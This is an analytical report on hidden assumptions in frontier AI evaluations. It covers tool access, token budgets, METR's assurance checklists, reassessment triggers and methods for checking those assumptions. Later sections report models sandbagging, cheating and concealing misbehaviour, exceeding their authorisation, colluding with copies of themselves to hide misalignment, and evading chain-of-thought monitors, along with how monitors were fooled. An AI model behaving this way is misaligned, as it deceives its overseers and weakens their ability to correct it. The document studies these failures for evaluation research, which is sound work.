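Since October, Fable's index score has risen from 166 to 174, a record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, and its work score has risen from 65% to 82%. Astra's index score rose by about five points, but its work score did not change. If the two rounds are comparable, a higher benchmark score came with much better work from one developer's model and no improvement in the other's.

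These results support METR's view for open-ended work by a single agent. They are weaker evidence about hacking, because models did best on well-defined tasks and an attacker doesn't need code that an employer would accept. An attacker can also try again or correct the model's mistakes.

The gap between benchmarks and work is shrinking too. Epoch dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so an average over the remaining tasks understates the progress. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 later scored 15.8% with a stronger scaffold. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. An evaluator who still discounted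 benchmark results by the gap METR saw in 2025 would now make models look too safe.

### Which way each assumption errs

| Assumption | How it makes models look | Evidence for the error |
|---|---|---|
| A model without tools shows what its users could do | Too safe | Strong for hacking, weak for biology |
| A small token budget is enough | Too safe | Strong for hacking, weak for biological advice |
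| Little training compute means little danger | Too safe, for small models | Moderate |
| One agent's score shows what many could do together | Too safe | Moderate, mostly from one incident |
| The model does not recognise the test | Either | Weak for capability scores |
| A passed task is a solved task | Too dangerous | Strong for software tasks, but varies by model |
| Written knowledge becomes laboratory skill | Too dangerous | Moderate, from one large trial of 2025 models |
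| Benchmark success carries over to real work | Too dangerous | Strong for open-ended office work, but the gap is shrinking |

One evaluation can contain errors in both directions. A written biology test of a model without tools overestimates what a novice could do in a lab with the model's help, and may underestimate what the model could do as an agent on a computer. Nobody has measured both errors for the same model, so an evaluator has no basis for assuming they cancel out.

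### What false alarms cost

The earlier worked example assumed a test that never flags a safe model. Suppose instead that the test flags 40% of safe models because it rewards skills that don't carry over to the real world. Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and the test catches 180 of them, but it also flags 320 of the 800 safe ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags are false. Null results are also less reassuring, since about 4% are now wrong instead of 2%.

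Some of these alarms make it harder for legitimate users to get access to models. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2. This requirement is reasonable if the model could help someone make a weapon, but if the evaluators have overestimated the danger, it slows research on vaccines and software defence for little benefit.

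Government responses can do more harm. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in 2026, three days after its release, because of a reported jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Access returned after a few weeks. In *AI #175*, thezvi, a critic of the decision, argues that the order rested on a misunderstanding and led to some counterproductive restrictions that outlasted it. This alarm was about safeguards rather than capability, but a mistaken capability result could lead to the same kind of order.

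A few weeks without a model is a small loss compared with a pandemic, so evaluators have good reason to accept many false alarms about biological weapons. They have less reason to leave those alarms unexamined, because a developer can keep its safeguards in place while a laboratory trial checks the result of a written test, then relax them if the danger turns out to be small.

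## How can an evaluator tell that an assumption is ceasing to hold?

Outdated assumptions can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't correct for them by adding the same safety margin to every score. They have to notice when a particular assumption fails, which they can miss even if they know about the assumption. AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier models, but nothing prompted it to reassess that risk when the models improved.

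A written record can prompt evaluators to recheck an assumption. It should include the assumption, the evidence for it, an observation that would count against it, and how evaluators will respond to that observation. Evaluators should agree on the observation and the response before testing, because someone rushing to finish before a release can explain away almost any surprise.

### Choosing which assumptions to record

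A single evaluation depends on more assumptions than anyone can monitor. Intelligence analysts and military planners have long had the same problem, and two of their methods work well for evaluations too.

In the key assumptions check, which the CIA described in a training manual released in 2009, analysts start from a conclusion and write down everything that would have to be true for it to follow, including premises nobody has stated. They ask how confident they are in each premise, what would undermine it, and whether it was true in the past but may no longer be. They then keep only the premises that the conclusion depends on. The manual's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but police arrested two Black men with a blue car.

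If someone had applied this check to the claim that 2023 models did not make biological attacks easier to plan, one premise would have been that attackers use a model only through a chat window. The check is good for exposing what a group takes for granted, if someone in the group thinks to say it. But it describes the situation on one day and gives no guidance on when to look again.

Assumption-based planning is designed to help planners notice when an assumption is ceasing to hold. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army and published it in 1993. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. For assumptions that are both, planners choose signposts, which are events or measurements that show an assumption becoming more vulnerable. They also choose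 shaping actions to help the assumption stay true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

In early 2024, the assumption that users would have no tools was load-bearing, because any claim about what people could do with a model depended on it. It was also vulnerable, since companies were already adding code interpreters to their products. A suitable signpost would have been a published case of a model failing a task without tools and succeeding with them. Delaying users' access to tools would have been a shaping action to keep the assumption true, and keeping an agent version of the test ready would have been a hedge against its failure.

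The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to state a threat model's key assumptions, such as the tools, skills and resources an attack needs. Companies should then revise those assumptions in light of incident reports, threat intelligence and new research, according to the report.

### METR's assurance checklist

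METR's work with OpenAI is the most developed public example of evaluators recording their assumptions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it introduced an assurance checklist, a set of questions for the developer about things outsiders can't observe, such as how it trained the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements were not misleading. Sato explained in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR redacted the checklist's exact wording and some of its details from the public report.

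METR published more in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its report pairs five assumptions with summaries of what OpenAI had told it.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not suppress relevant capabilities or directly train the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
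| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in effective training compute, and OpenAI has no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
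| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and humans have some oversight of security-critical uses |
| The assumptions behind the forecast's 20-hour upper bound are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. A false answer could therefore have gone unnoticed, but without the checklist METR would have had to make the same assumptions without any answers. The table is also incomplete because it does not say what would count against each assumption or what METR would do in that case. Elsewhere in the report, METR says that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could invalidate its forecast.

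METR worked to a tight timetable, sending the checklist on 5 November and receiving the most critical answers on 10 November. OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final on 11 November, and warned a day later that a bug might have affected the results. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The five assumptions did not cover whether the copy of the model under test worked properly, and METR learned of the problem from OpenAI.

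Assurances also need renewing, because an answer such as "the model fits the trend" may be true of one model but not the next. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to key claims from a pilot questionnaire.

### Changing what the test holds fixed

An evaluator can test some assumptions directly by listing what every run has in common, such as the tools, the scaffold, the token budget and the scoring rule, and then changing one of these to something a determined user could arrange. The evaluator then repeats a sample of the tasks and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

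METR made several such changes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% time horizon it had estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes. After reading failed runs, it removed seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked, and the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating as success instead gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours. METR kept its conclusion because it thought even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers it was assessing.

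The combined result is useful because errors can reinforce one another. If the effects of the two changes had simply multiplied, the horizon would have been just under 5 hours. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, since five features with two settings each give 32 combinations. An evaluator can save money by first making all the unfavourable changes at once. If the result stays well below the threshold, the evaluator has little need to find out which change mattered most.

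METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one that condensed the record of earlier steps. Both appeared to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. This is some evidence that METR had not chosen a poor scaffold, but testing two alternatives cannot rule out that someone will build a better one.

METR also checked the test's upper limit by calculating the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task. The horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. This composite benefits from lucky runs and possibly from cheating, so the tasks would stop measuring a real model reliably at a shorter horizon. Both figures are below the 20 hours METR was using as its limit, so the tasks could not have measured a model at that level. This should have been treated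 as a sign that the tasks needed replacing before any model reached 10 hours. Seven months later, METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours on a later version of the suite, and METR did not consider the figure robust.

A reassuring result from any of these checks applies only to the model and tasks tested. Changing how cheating was treated shifted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about an hour, but it shifted Sol's from 11 hours to more than 270. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the checks for each new generation of models. The checks also provide no evidence about features that nobody thought to change.

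### Running older models again

When scores rise, the models or the testing method may have improved. An evaluator can separate the two effects by retesting an older model with the new method.

Removing the seven faulty tasks raised the measured horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%. On the original tasks, METR had measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and one 18% longer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Comparing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's corrected 3 hours 28 minutes with GPT-5's uncorrected figure would have shown a 52% increase, mostly because the tasks had changed.

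It is harder to separate the method's contribution from the model's when a new method helps newer models more. On a single attempt at Meta's buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 with the original prompt and 0.04 with Naptime, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 and 0.71. The total gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original prompt to GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime is 0.70. The method accounts for 0.03 of this and the model for 0.67 if we rerun the old model with Naptime, but 0.69 and 0.01 if we instead run the new model with the original prompt. Neither split is right by itself, because nearly all the gain came from using the newer model and Naptime together.

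Evaluators should therefore run all four combinations where they can. A large difference between the two answers is a warning that the old method is becoming less adequate as models improve. This comparison is impossible once the developer withdraws the older model, and it cannot reveal abilities that both methods fail to draw out.

### Matched tests for awareness

An evaluator can test whether a model's capability score drops when it recognises a test by preparing two versions of each task that differ only in signs of testing, such as file names, artificial data or a statement that the task is a benchmark. The set should include both dangerous tasks and harmless ones of similar difficulty. If the signs merely distract the model, scores should fall on both kinds of task, but if the model is hiding dangerous abilities, they should fall more on the dangerous ones.

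Suppose the signs lower the success rate from 60% to 45% on dangerous tasks and from 70% to 66% on harmless ones. The drops are 15 and 4 points, so distraction leaves 11 points unexplained. With 100 independent runs in each of the four groups, the standard error of this 11-point difference is nearly 10 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 300 runs per group for the difference to be twice its standard error.

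The leftover drop could also come from refusals, so the evaluator should count those separately. A more serious weakness is that a model may recognise both versions as tests, in which case the scores would match even if it were sandbagging on both. Comparing tests with real use avoids this, but evaluators can rarely find real attempts at dangerous tasks that match the test tasks, and they can't ethically arrange them.

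### Reading transcripts and incident reports

The methods above require an evaluator to suspect a specific problem. Reading transcripts can reveal problems nobody was looking for, such as an agent that keeps trying to use a missing tool or spends its time working out how the grader works.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An automated monitor checked 51 of them for sandbagging and flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it worked equally well on real cases, it would have had about an 87% chance of catching at least one in the 51 transcripts if the model had openly considered sandbagging in 5% of its runs, but only about a 33% chance if the model had done so in 1%. METR said the sample was too small for confident conclusions and hoped to check the reasoning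 in all its main runs in future. That would still miss any sandbagging that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

Incident reports also help, because they cover situations that no evaluator designed. An evaluator can describe each incident in the threat model's terms: who wanted the harm, which steps they took, and what resources they had. If the incident doesn't fit those terms, the threat model is missing something. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no person was the attacker, and the resources included the discoveries of hundreds of other agents.

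The exercise works for near misses as well as disasters. If OpenAI's staff had tried to describe the security alert that preceded the attack as an event in their threat model, they might have seen that a supposedly isolated test was reaching other systems, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Incident reports arrive late and omit undetected incidents, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that an assumption still holds.

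### When must developers reassess a model?

Finding that an assumption has failed achieves little if nobody then has to act. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter came from working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, contains the most detailed list of triggers. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the European market, and again whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. The code gives these examples:

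- A condition that the developer had itself listed as invalidating the justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities, inclinations or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference-time compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways, or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
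- Other developments have weakened the link between the evaluations and the real world, materially improved evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as one for major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. But in the code's examples, a developer may also have to reassess a model it hasn't changed if someone else publishes a scaffold that makes the model much more capable.

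The developer must complete the assessment before it releases a deliberate change, and otherwise within a reasonable time. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It may skip an update if the model's capabilities, inclinations and means of acting have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. Between full assessments, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, which may include increases in training or inference-time compute.

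A developer with an outdated test may sincerely believe that nothing has changed, and so mistakenly claim the exemption for unchanged capabilities. Six months between reports is also a long time in some fields. At AISI's capped estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the time horizon for security tasks would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in that period.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, relies on a regular schedule and on the company's own judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment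 or automated research than any it has analysed. If someone discovers a much better way to use an already released model, neither condition for a separate analysis clearly applies, and the discovery may have to wait for the next regular report.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, except for some low-risk deployments. It repeats the full assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes these gains could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google does not commit to testing more often, but it may do so if progress suggests that its safety buffer has become inadequate.

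OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. METR's published table does not record such conditions. OpenAI (2026) says its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach.

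Not every developer goes this far. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies covered the timing of evaluations and only seven covered elicitation. The developer usually decides whether a change is "material" or "significant". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy, welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

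### A complete record for a fixed token budget

The following record shows what an evaluator might write for a set of hacking tasks. The evaluator normally allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt and would call for stronger safeguards if the success rate reached 20%. The trigger levels are illustrative.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A larger token budget would not raise this model's success rate to 20% |
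| Scope | This model, scaffold and set of tasks, and an attacker who can spend $100 per attempt |
| Why it is load-bearing | If it is false, the null result does not support release without stronger safeguards |
| Evidence for it | In an international exercise, two models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens |
| Evidence against it | In AISI's tests, models released in November 2025 were still improving at 50 million |
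| Check | Run 30 randomly chosen tasks five times each with a cap of 50 million tokens |
| Signpost A | The success rate at 50 million tokens is at least 5 points higher than at 2.5 million, or reaches 15% |
| Response to A | Report the old score only as a lower bound, keep the stronger safeguards in place, and run all the tasks at 50 million |
| Signpost B | Three or more of the 150 runs first succeed after 25 million tokens |
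| Response to B | Treat the curve as still rising, and raise the cap before claiming any upper limit |
| Other reasons to repeat the check | A new model or scaffold, a tenfold fall in price, or a reported attack that used more tokens than the cap |
| Responsibility and expiry | A named evaluator repeats the check within six months and reports to whoever decides on release |

The check's 150 runs would cost about $1,500 at AISI's average of about $10 per run. Signpost B can work with this few because it counts late successes within one set of runs instead of comparing separate samples. If the last doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points to the success rate, as in AISI's illustration, about eight runs should succeed late, and the chance of seeing at least three is about 99%. If the curve is nearly flat and the last doubling adds only 0.3 points, the chance of a false alarm, meaning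 three or more late successes, is about 1%. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the real error rates would be somewhat higher.

The evidence in this example already points against the assumption for recent models, so an evaluator should run the check before publishing a null result. The record also covers only one scaffold, so the evaluator needs another record if attackers divide the work among several agents.

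### Would these methods have given earlier warning?

Three assumptions from earlier sections offer a rough test. For each one, the table compares the first strong public evidence against it with an identifiable change in practice.

| Assumption | Evidence against it | Change in practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model without tools shows what users could do | June 2024: Project Zero publishes the Naptime results | July 2025: OpenAI applies its High biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, and the EU code lists new tools as a reason to reassess | 13 months |
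| A small token budget is enough | March 2026: AISI and Irregular publish their tests | Mid-2026: AISI reports time horizons with a 50-million-token cap | 3 to 4 months |
| The model does not recognise the test | March 2025: Apollo Research reports awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7 | August 2025: METR checks GPT-5's reasoning for deliberate underperformance | 5 months |

These dates involve judgement. ARC Evals was testing agents in early 2023, so its threat model never had the gap. The change in token budgets happened at AISI, not across the field, since most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined did not state a budget. The comparison for tools is also between different subjects, hacking and biology. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

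Varying the test, by combining the exploitation problems and the code interpreter in Meta's April 2024 suite, might have exposed the problem with tools two months before Project Zero did. The response took another 13 months, although the evidence was public by then. For token budgets, detection took about as long as the response, because the first models that clearly broke the assumption came out four months before AISI published its results. Transcripts were enough to show that models recognised tests, but not whether this lowered capability scores.

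Developers can respond much faster when they have agreed in advance what a result will mean. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework already defined what a score near a threshold meant. In 2024, most evaluators' procedures had no comparable rule for interpreting the Naptime results.

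The methods look better in hindsight than they are, because all three assumptions in the table are known to have failed. Evaluators also doubted many assumptions that held. For example, METR doubted its token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in November 2025, its scaffolds, but neither doubt was borne out. Suppose an evaluator tracks 20 assumptions and four fail during a year. If the signposts flag three of those four and a quarter of the 16 that hold, the evaluator gets seven alarms, four of them false. These false alarms are tolerable if each leads to a $1,500 check, but much less so if each leads to a laboratory trial with 153 people. Evaluators should reserve expensive checks for assumptions that their conclusions depend on and that more than one signpost has flagged.

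Recording assumptions does not help with those that evaluators have not noticed. METR's five assumptions of November 2025 did not cover separately launched agents working together, which became important in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly where a model's capabilities depend on its tools, prompts and surroundings. Transcripts and incident reports help most with unnoticed assumptions, because a reader can spot something odd in them without having predicted it.

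Outside review helps less if the reviewers share the assumption. Walsh criticised the biological studies of early 2024 in detail but did not object to the absence of tools. The Frontier Model Forum observed in February 2026 that most companies' thresholds for cyberattacks cover either help for unskilled attackers or fully automated attacks, and generally leave out what skilled, well-funded groups might do with a model. Anthropic had already described a state-sponsored group using Claude for cyberattacks.

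Project Zero saw the flaw in Meta's exploitation tests because its members find software vulnerabilities for a living, and none of them would try to do it without running the program. Evaluators could look for similar reviewers, such as working security researchers or laboratory technicians, and before showing them the test, ask how they would do the task.

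## Which assumptions in use today look exposed?

Evaluations in late 2026 still depend on assumptions that better models could soon make false. Evaluators assume that their tasks are hard enough to show how capable a model is, and that a model that does poorly on them cannot cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. When a model is capable enough to cause one, they have to judge its aims, mostly by watching for misbehaviour and reading its written reasoning.

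### Are the tasks hard enough for the next model?

METR bases its widely quoted time horizons on a suite of software tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

Models caught up with METR's task suite within months. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what the suite can measure. By June, METR did not trust any of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

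A time horizon becomes unreliable near the top of a suite because evaluators may have to extrapolate past the longest tasks. They fit a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks and 20 of 31 sixteen-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. The curve is still above 50% at sixteen hours, so the evaluator has to extend it. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each doubling of task length, the horizon is about 46 hours. If the model had solved two more of the sixteen-hour tasks, the horizon would be about 200 hours.

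The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR found in March that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the 50% time horizons of recent AI models, and many would raise their 80% horizons. So the published 50% figures are not obviously too low, even though the suite was running out of hard tasks.

METR replaced part of the suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical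 arguments.

These results are the best reason to think that evaluators can still build tasks hard enough for the next model. But if every model scores zero on a task, the score doesn't show how close any of them came, and a model could improve a great deal before it designed one useful evaluation. Tasks that staff must grade by hand are also hard to fit into a release schedule. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks.

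A suite has stopped working for a model when the model solves more than half of the longest tasks, or when two or three tasks determine whether it crosses a threshold.

### Does limited capability still prevent catastrophe?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capability rather than alignment. For current models, METR considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument and describes it as the simplest case a developer can make for safety.

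Anthropic makes a similar argument about automated research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as far from being able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. METR's test of the same model did not assess alignment either.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It examined rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

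The same study found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

#### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's next large study suggests that those months may bring more progress than they once did. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

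The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty.

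The faster rate of improvement shortens the time for which METR's June judgement is likely to hold. It doesn't contradict that judgement, because faster improvement doesn't mean that today's models can cause a catastrophe. If models were a year away, at the old rate, from being able to sustain a rogue deployment, they would get there in about nine months at 1.3 times that rate, six months at twice the rate, and four months at three times the rate. If their developer published a risk report every six months, they could gain that ability between two reports.

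The assessment also casts doubt on using the replacement of researchers as the test of danger. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Such acceleration seems to have happened by October. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, so a model can be far from replacing researchers while the company's progress doubles.

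Evaluators who see only released models may notice such a change late. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

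The doubling should be treated with caution. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and so may overstate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR's team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

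Outsiders can't easily resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

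The assumption probably still holds, mainly because the skills improving fastest, such as programming, are not the ones that rogue agents lacked. Stealth and strategic judgement need not improve at the same pace, and results on METR's new judgement tasks suggest that they have not so far. The Hugging Face attack is a reason for less confidence, because agents that pooled their discoveries got further than METR thought a single agent could.

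A company could test the assumption with an exercise in which agents try to keep a hidden deployment running while staff who know it exists try to find and stop it. If the agents succeed, the company can no longer rely on their limited capability for protection. A sharp rise in scores on stealth tests would be an earlier warning.

### Would serious misalignment be visible?

Once models are capable of dangerous actions, safety depends on whether they are inclined to take them. Evaluators judge this partly from the misbehaviour they have already caught. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but in fairly obvious ways, which METR found somewhat reassuring. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this behaviour and was willing to report it, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking.

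METR also said its confidence could weaken if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Visible misbehaviour fell sharply within three months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in none. According to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 is also much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries.

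Either better alignment or better concealment would produce such a drop. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and expects 90% of aligned models to pass a test of misbehaviour. If only 30% of misaligned models would pass, a pass lowers the probability of serious misalignment to about 1.7%. If misaligned models have learned to pass 90% of the time, it stays at 5%.

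OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified how its honeypot test related to the model's training. This relationship matters because a model trained on similar situations might have learned to behave well only in those situations.

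Recorded incidents still give the assumption some support. METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A model could be hiding such aims, but it would need the stealth that METR found lacking in early 2026. The support therefore depends partly on models' limited stealth and will weaken as they improve.

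METR does not think an ordinary pre-release evaluation can settle the matter. In its newer proposal for assessing loss of control, it wants to analyse developers' internal incidents and ask whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The assumption would clearly have failed if such an investigation found that a model with a clean record had been covertly pursuing its own aims. A weaker sign would be misbehaviour falling while the ability to evade monitors grows, and GPT-6 Astra shows that combination.

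### Does written reasoning show what a model is doing?

Evaluators read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) to check whether it is cheating, sandbagging or hiding its aims. METR used it to look for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR also took reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, partly because OpenAI avoided training against the model's written reasoning.

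There is a strong technical reason to expect this reasoning to be informative. A model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so a long calculation or plan must pass through text. According to METR, none of the four companies' most capable models in early 2026 could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR also tested models on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and concluded that the most advanced ones relied on it for hard tasks.

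A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A model that has to write out its plans would be similarly easy to catch if monitors read them.

The argument covers only tasks hard enough to need written reasoning, and it doesn't guarantee that the text is honest. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show weaknesses on both points. The model's card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning, with lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model was better at evading such monitors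 in some tests.

Training can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less informative. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical forum post, describes three incidents, including one in which Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to oversight during training. It is unclear how much these incidents changed the models' reasoning.

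Checks for sandbagging become much less sensitive if even some cases leave no readable trace. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had openly considered sandbagging in 5% of its runs, METR's monitor would have had about an 87% chance of catching at least one case in the transcripts it read. That chance would have fallen to about 64% if only half of those cases had left a readable trace, and to about 40% if only a quarter had.

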